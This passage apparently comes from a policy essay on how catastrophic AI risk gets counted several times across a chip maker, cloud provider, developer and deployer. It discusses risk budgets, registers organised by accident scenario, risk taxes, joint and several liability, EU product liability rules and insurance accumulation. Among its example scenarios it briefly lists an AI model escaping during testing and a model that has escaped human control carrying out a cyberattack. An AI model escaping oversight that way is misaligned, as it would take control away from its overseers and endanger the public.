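With the companies' permission, researchers could test some of this by posing as customers with false identities and trying to buy chips or rent computing from several suppliers. They could then attempt harmless versions of an attack through a deployer's product, repeating the test for all sixteen combinations of four safeguards switched on or off. Comparing the results would show how much each safeguard adds when the others are already in place, which a regulator needs to know before deciding whom to charge.

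The tests would need many attempts. In the running example, an attempted attack has a 0.2% chance of getting past all four safeguards. A thousand attempts would produce about two successes, which would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.7%. Testing each safeguard separately would require far fewer attempts but would miss cases where one stolen password defeats two safeguards.

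Researchers would also need to measure how much each precaution costs and how many honest customers it wrongly turns away. Otherwise, a cloud provider could get a perfect score by rejecting everyone. Even perfect tests wouldn't measure how many people try to carry out an attack. That number depends partly on the safeguards, because some attackers will give up if they expect to fail and others will look for a way that doesn't involve AI.

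## What repeated counting does to a budget, a tax and a payout

All four companies in the running example can truthfully record a risk of 0.001, but their entries describe the same attack. Whether that matters depends on how people use the entries. A regulator who adds them up to check a safety limit will count the same risk four times. A regulator who taxes each company on its entry can give all four the right incentive, but will collect too much money. Victims benefit from having several companies to claim compensation from, as long as nobody recovers the same loss twice.

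### A limit on total risk

Suppose a regulator tolerates a yearly catastrophic risk of 0.002 for the whole industry, and the attack in the running example is the only risk. The true risk of 0.001 is half the limit. But the four entries add up to 0.004, twice the limit, so the regulator might ban a product that meets the standard.

Adding up the entries in effect lowers the limit from 0.002 to 0.0005. A chain of two companies would face a limit of 0.001, and a company that did everything itself would face the full 0.002. The limit would therefore depend on how many companies shared the work, which need not be related to the danger.

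Counting only the risk that each company could cause alone would be a worse mistake than double counting. The attack needs all four safeguards to fail, so every entry would be zero. A hundred separate supply chains like this one would have a combined risk of about 9.5% a year, but their accounts would still total zero.

Campos and colleagues suggest that developers treat risk tolerance as a budget. A developer may take on risk up to the limit and choose how to divide it among capabilities. If it wants a model that is better at coding, for example, it might set aside more of the budget for cyberattack risk. It then translates the budget into measurable conditions. If the model scores above a certain level on a hacking test, the developer must stop development until its security reaches a matching level.

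However, their risk tolerance is a total for all of society, not a budget for one developer. If ten developers each treated a yearly limit of 1% as their own, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year could reach 9.6%. Counting the same allowance ten times would make the industry look safer than it is.

The same problem can occur inside a company. Campos and colleagues want each developer to keep a risk register, an up-to-date list of its risks, and suggest recording the risk level of its riskiest model. If a developer had two models, each with a 0.6% yearly chance of causing a different disaster, its register would show 0.6% when the total yearly risk was about 1.2%.

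In practice, most thresholds apply to what a single model can do, and each company sets its own. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared three developers' policies on cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm a model would cause, OpenAI's depend on what the model can do, and Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. No law enforces a common minimum. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but not for having a weaker one than its rivals. The state's $1 billion figure defines how large an incident must be to count as catastrophic, but does not limit how likely one may be.

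A company-wide threshold would be a step towards a budget, but developers have made little progress on setting one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one provider 9% on how well it had set a risk tolerance. It recommended that the provider state the maximum risk it would accept in each area, preferably as a probability and an amount of harm.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) describes how the United States used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and the blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, close to the sum of the old ones. That worked because the three limits covered different accidents, whereas the accounts of the four AI companies all cover the same one.

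Developers at the same layer can also count a risk twice. Suppose two developers offer equally dangerous models and an attacker could use either. Each model adds the whole risk compared with a world without AI, so adding the two gives twice the true figure. If the comparison is instead with a world that already has the other model, each adds nothing. Koessler and colleagues say it is unclear which comparison a threshold should use, and worry that each company might behave recklessly because it expected its competitors to. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* similarly warns that total risk could rise unnoticed if companies keep comparing their models with the latest on the market.

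*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a scoring system modelled on the capital rules for banks. A model's score is the amount of computing used to train it, multiplied by two factors between zero and one, one for its autonomy and one for its reach. Reach includes the downstream products and users the model could affect. A regulator could use these scores to decide which models need the most protection, but if it also scored every deployer this way, it would count the downstream users again.

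Estimates for society as a whole avoid double counting between companies but not between types of risk. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe above 5% for each of 24 risks, and above 10% for five of them, even assuming cost-effective precautions. Adding these up would give more than 120%, but a probability can't exceed 100%. Some catastrophes would count under several risks, such as a cyberattack by a model that had escaped human control. But one risk is enough to raise concern, because many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

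### One entry for each accident

A regulator could avoid most of this confusion by organising its register around accidents instead of companies. Each accident scenario would have one line, one probability and a list of every company with duties under it. The next table adds two invented scenarios to the running example:

| Scenario | Yearly risk | Companies with duties |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody uses the deployer's product to attack a power grid | 0.0010 | All four |
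| A thief steals the model's weights and causes a disaster with them | 0.0004 | Cloud provider, developer |
| The model escapes during testing and causes a disaster | 0.0002 | Cloud provider, developer |
| Total | 0.0016 | |

The total is within the limit of 0.002. If each company kept its own account instead, the chip maker and the deployer would each record 0.001, and the cloud provider and the developer would each record 0.0016. Their entries would add up to 0.0052.

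The register would also list each company's duties. In the entry for the grid attack, the chip maker would have to vet its buyers and the deployer would have to watch for suspicious users. A company couldn't avoid its duty because another company was listed in the same entry, and adding a company to the entry wouldn't change the total.

Existing rules do something similar inside a single company. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers following the EU's code must assign four responsibilities: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring how it is managed, and checking that the management works. A shared register would need similar roles across companies, and someone to own the whole line. Otherwise each company might check only its own safeguard, with nobody checking whether several could fail together.

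*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a different register, which would tie every AI system to at least one person or company with legal responsibility for it. That would help a regulator find the right companies after an accident, but it wouldn't produce a total, because one system can cause many kinds of accident and one accident can involve several systems.

The hardest part of running a register of scenarios would be keeping the lines separate. If a thief steals the weights and uses them to attack a power grid, the attack could belong on the first line or the second. The regulator could classify each accident by the first safeguard to fail or by the route the attacker took, but it would have to use the same rule every time. It would also need failure rates from every company on a line, which the companies may measure differently. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), laws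 and international commitments call for developers to assess large-scale risks but leave most of the method undefined.

A register also leaves out accidents that nobody has thought of, so a regulator could keep part of the budget in reserve for them. Under a limit of 0.002, for example, it might allow the known scenarios to use only 0.0015, which the three in the table would slightly exceed.

### Taxes that pile up

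A turnover tax takes a percentage of every company's sales, so it taxes the same value repeatedly along a supply chain. Each company's sales include the cost of what it bought, which was already taxed when its suppliers sold it. A value-added tax (VAT) avoids this by letting each company deduct the tax on its purchases.

Suppose each of the four companies adds $10 million of value to a product, and both taxes are 10%. In millions of dollars, ignoring any effect of the taxes on prices:

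| Company | Sales | Turnover tax | VAT on sales | Deduction for purchases | VAT paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cloud provider | 20 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Developer | 30 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Deployer | 40 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | | | 4 |

The final product sells for $40 million. VAT comes to 10% of that price, but the turnover tax comes to 25%. If one company owned all four layers, it would make a single sale and pay only $4 million under either tax. The turnover tax therefore rewards companies for buying their suppliers, while VAT leaves them no better or worse off. West Germany had such a turnover tax until it switched to VAT in 1968, and one of the main complaints about the old tax was that it put independent companies at a disadvantage.

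If each company is charged for the full expected harm from AI, the charges add up along the supply chain, as they do under a turnover tax. If nobody takes precautions, charging four companies for the same $100 million of expected harm collects $400 million. Unlike in a turnover tax, the repetition has a purpose, because each company has to face the whole harm to have the right incentive. But the extra $300 million can still drive useful products out of the market and encourage companies to merge.

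### Mergers, refunds and credits

Suppose the regulator charges each company once, however many layers it works in. A company that owned all four layers would pay one charge instead of four. It would still take the right precautions, because it would still pay for the whole harm. After taking them, it would pay $25 million in charges and $15 million for precautions. Four separate companies would pay $115 million in total for the same level of safety, so merging would save $75 million a year.

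The rule would favour companies that are already large. Google works in all four layers, whereas a start-up that rents computing power and buys access to a model depends on several other companies, each with a charge to pass on. Over time, these charges could leave fewer independent companies in the market.

A merger might also make the safeguards less independent. If the cloud provider's safeguard then failed whenever the developer's did, expected harm after precautions would rise from $25 million to $250 million. A regulator that noticed would raise the charge to match, and the merger would no longer be profitable. If the regulator still assumed that the safeguards were independent, the merged company would save $75 million a year while society lost $225 million.

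Charging once for each layer would remove the reward, but, as before, merged companies would then buy precautions that aren't worth their cost. A fixed refund works better. Suppose each of the four companies pays the $25 million charge and gets back $18.75 million, whatever precautions it takes. Each then pays a net $6.25 million, so together they pay for the harm once. If two of them merge, they escape one charge, so the regulator cuts their combined refund by $25 million, from $37.5 million to $12.5 million. The merged company then pays a net $12.5 million, as the two did before. If a company split up, the regulator would reverse the calculation. But it would have to know who owned whom and decide how to treat part ownership, such as Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic.

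Copying VAT directly would not work. Suppose each company could deduct the risk charges that its suppliers had already paid. The chip maker would pay $100 million. The other three would each owe $100 million, deduct $100 million and pay nothing. The total would be right, but the deployer would gain nothing by improving its safeguard, because its charge and its deduction would both fall to $50 million. The deduction would turn the full charge into a control-point charge on the chip maker, which has the most expensive precaution of the four. VAT works because each company adds its own value to tax, whereas no company in the running example adds a separate piece of the risk.

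### One loss and several liable companies

Joint and several liability lets courts hold several companies responsible for a whole loss without making them pay for it several times. A victim can claim the full amount from any liable company but can't recover more than the loss. Suppose an attack does $1 million of damage to somebody's health and home, and the chip maker, cloud provider, developer and deployer are all liable. That person could collect the $1 million from the developer and would then have no claim against the other three. The developer could ask them to contribute.

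*Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* (Kornhauser, 2013) illustrates when this rule makes sense with two hunters who fire carelessly at a movement in the bushes and hit the same person. If either shot would have killed the victim, nobody can divide the death between the hunters, and each is liable for all of it. If one shot wounds an arm and the other a leg, each hunter can pay for the injury he caused. The attack in the running example more closely resembles the first case, because no part of the damage can be attributed to one company alone.

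The overlap helps victims because they need to find only one company that can pay. This makes a claim worth more than if each company owed only its own share, and Kornhauser points out that the higher value also affects how careful the companies are. But the effect is weaker than that of a full charge. If all four companies can pay and they settle on equal shares, each pays a quarter of the bill, and their incentives are diluted again.

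### Software under the new EU rules

European courts will soon apply this rule to software. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including, under its introductory recitals, software that people use through the cloud. Companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they normally have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage.

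If a defective component makes a product defective, both the component's maker and the product's maker are liable for the whole damage. In the running example, the deployer's application would be the product and the developer's model a component. If the model was defective and made the application unsafe, a person injured in the attack could claim full compensation from either company. The developer could defend itself by proving that the fault lay in the design of the deployer's application or in the deployer's instructions. Neither company could reduce what it owed the victim by blaming the attacker or citing a contract.

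The chip maker and the cloud provider would probably escape liability. A chip that calculates correctly isn't defective just because its maker sold it to a careless buyer, and much the same is true of a cloud service with poor checks on its customers. But a cloud service might count as a component if the application couldn't work without it, so a flaw in the service itself, such as weak security, could make the provider liable. The directive can make several companies liable for the same loss, but only if they supplied something defective.

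After one company has paid, it can seek contributions from the others under national law, which the directive leaves to set the shares. There is an exception for small software companies. If a manufacturer builds such a company's software into its product and agrees by contract not to reclaim money from that company, the agreement is binding. The victim can still claim from either of them, so the exception changes who finally pays without reducing the compensation.

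Much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall outside these rules. Only individuals can claim, for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. They can't claim for property used only for work, or for data used for work even part of the time. A family could claim for a house that burned down during a blackout, but the grid operator couldn't claim for its transformers. The rules also exempt free and open-source software developed and supplied outside a commercial activity.

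Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and at least one, Austria, was running late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had published a draft for comment but, five days before the deadline, had not sent a bill to parliament.

The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament in which Socialist and Green members asked for new liability rules. The centre-right member who had led work on amending the AI Act replied that the Act was already a full rulebook.

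### Companies that can't pay

A company can't lose more than it owns, so a very large bill gives it no more reason to be careful than a bill that would just bankrupt it. Suppose the attack does $100 billion of damage, and the chip maker and the cloud provider can each pay $60 billion, the developer $10 billion and the deployer $1 billion. The result depends on how the law charges them after the attack:

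| Rule | Total bill | Amount the companies can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Full charge on each company | $400 billion | $131 billion |
| Equal shares | $100 billion | $61 billion |
| Developer alone | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Deployer alone | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Joint and several liability for all four | $100 billion | $100 billion |

With equal shares, the chip maker and the cloud provider pay $25 billion each, the other two pay all they have, and the victims are left $39 billion short. Under joint and several liability, the two richer companies cover the gap, and each pays $44.5 billion. Lawyers sometimes object that this punishes companies for being rich. The rule gives richer companies a reason to avoid partners who couldn't pay for an accident, but it may also make them refuse to work with small companies that are safe.

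The deployer would not spend $5 million on its precaution under any of these rules, because it has only $1 billion to lose. A budget has the same weakness if the only penalty for exceeding it is a fine after a disaster. Yearly charges and compulsory insurance work better because the company pays while it still has money.

When the liable companies are bankrupt or no longer exist, the EU directive lets member states compensate victims through existing or new schemes, preferably without public money. Such a scheme would help victims, but it would not help prevent harm unless companies paid into it according to their risk.

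### Making rivals cover the shortfall

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a leading AI developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other leading developers would have to pay the rest. Their shares would depend on how risky each one was. Friedman models the proposal on American guaranty associations, in which insurance companies pay the claims of insurers that go bankrupt.

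Suppose the developer in the running example is the only company liable for the attack and can pay $10 billion. Its $20 million precaution halves the yearly risk from 0.001 to 0.0005. That saves it only $5 million a year on average, so it doesn't take the precaution. Under Friedman's proposal, its rivals would owe the other $90 billion, so the same precaution would save them an average of $45 million a year. They could pay the developer a little over $15 million to take the precaution and still save nearly $30 million.

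With four equally risky rivals, each would save $11.25 million, so none would pay the $15 million alone, and at least two would have to cooperate. Friedman expects developers to reach safety agreements, share tools and pay for audits, and suggests an exemption from competition law in case that law hindered them. Like many large American law firms, rivals might also form a mutual insurer and charge safer members less.

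Having rivals pay could create moral hazard, which means that people take more risks when somebody else will pay for the consequences. Friedman's simplest answer is that rivals would pay nothing until the responsible company had paid all it could. In the example, the developer would still have $10 billion at stake, as it does now. If the rivals instead covered everything above $2 billion, the precaution would be worth only $1 million a year to the developer.

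Friedman nevertheless sees a case for stepping in earlier. A bankrupt developer might have been close to an important advance in safety, or a less scrupulous company might buy what was left of it. The law could then make the developer repay its rivals' payments as loans, or deny it government grants. Friedman also argues that moral hazard already exists, because victims bear the losses that a company can't pay. Moving those losses to other developers would at least shift them to companies with some influence over the industry.

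That is a good argument, but it depends on rivals knowing one another's risks, and a developer may know very little about a competitor's security or unreleased models. The method for setting the shares is also questionable. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from factors such as computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI. None of these falls when a company improves its safeguards, so the formula would reward developers more for staying small than for being careful.

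The proposal also covers only one layer. If legislators created a similar pool for cloud providers, they would have to decide which pool paid first. Otherwise, both might set aside money for the same $90 billion, just as nuclear suppliers would have bought insurance their customers already had. A catastrophe could also reduce the value of every AI company at once, so the rivals might be unable to pay when victims needed the money.

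### One event and several insurance policies

Insurers routinely deal with repeated counting. Suppose one insurer sells each of the four companies a policy that pays up to $1 billion if that company is liable for an attack. If each policy has a 0.001 chance of paying out in full each year, the insurer expects to pay $4 million a year, whether the claims arrive together or separately.

How much money the insurer needs to keep available, however, depends on whether the four risks are independent. If they were, the chance of paying all four policies in one year would be one in a trillion, and the insurer could safely ignore it. But all four policies cover the same attack, so the chance is one in a thousand. An insurer that kept only $1 billion would be $3 billion short if the attack happened.

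Insurers call this build-up of claims from one event "accumulation". To track it, they list events that could affect many customers, find every policy that each event would trigger, and add up the most they might have to pay. They can use the locations of insured buildings to find the policies an earthquake would trigger. If a large cloud provider fails, they need to know which customers depend on it, and customers who use the cloud through another company's software may not know that they do. The method resembles the register of scenarios. The insurer counts the event's probability once, but counts its cost under every policy.

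Even then, adding up the policies can overstate what the insurer would owe. If an attack did $2 billion of damage, the victims could recover no more than that, so the insurer would not pay them the full $4 billion. If the attack did $100 billion of damage, the insurer would pay all four policies in full.

The policies also have to define a single event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers spent years in court over whether the two plane strikes were one event or two. A finding of two events could double what an insurer owed, and juries reached different answers for different insurers because their policies were worded differently. An AI agent that attacked twenty power grids over several weeks would raise the same question.

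Private insurers can't cover every loss of this size. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, notes that governments sometimes act as the insurer of last resort for nuclear accidents, but questions whether they should use public money to support private AI companies. A government that agreed to do so would need its own record of how claims from a single event could accumulate. If four insurers had each bought cover from the same reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers, one attack could bring all four claims to that reinsurer at once, and the government might find that it had counted the same source of money four times.
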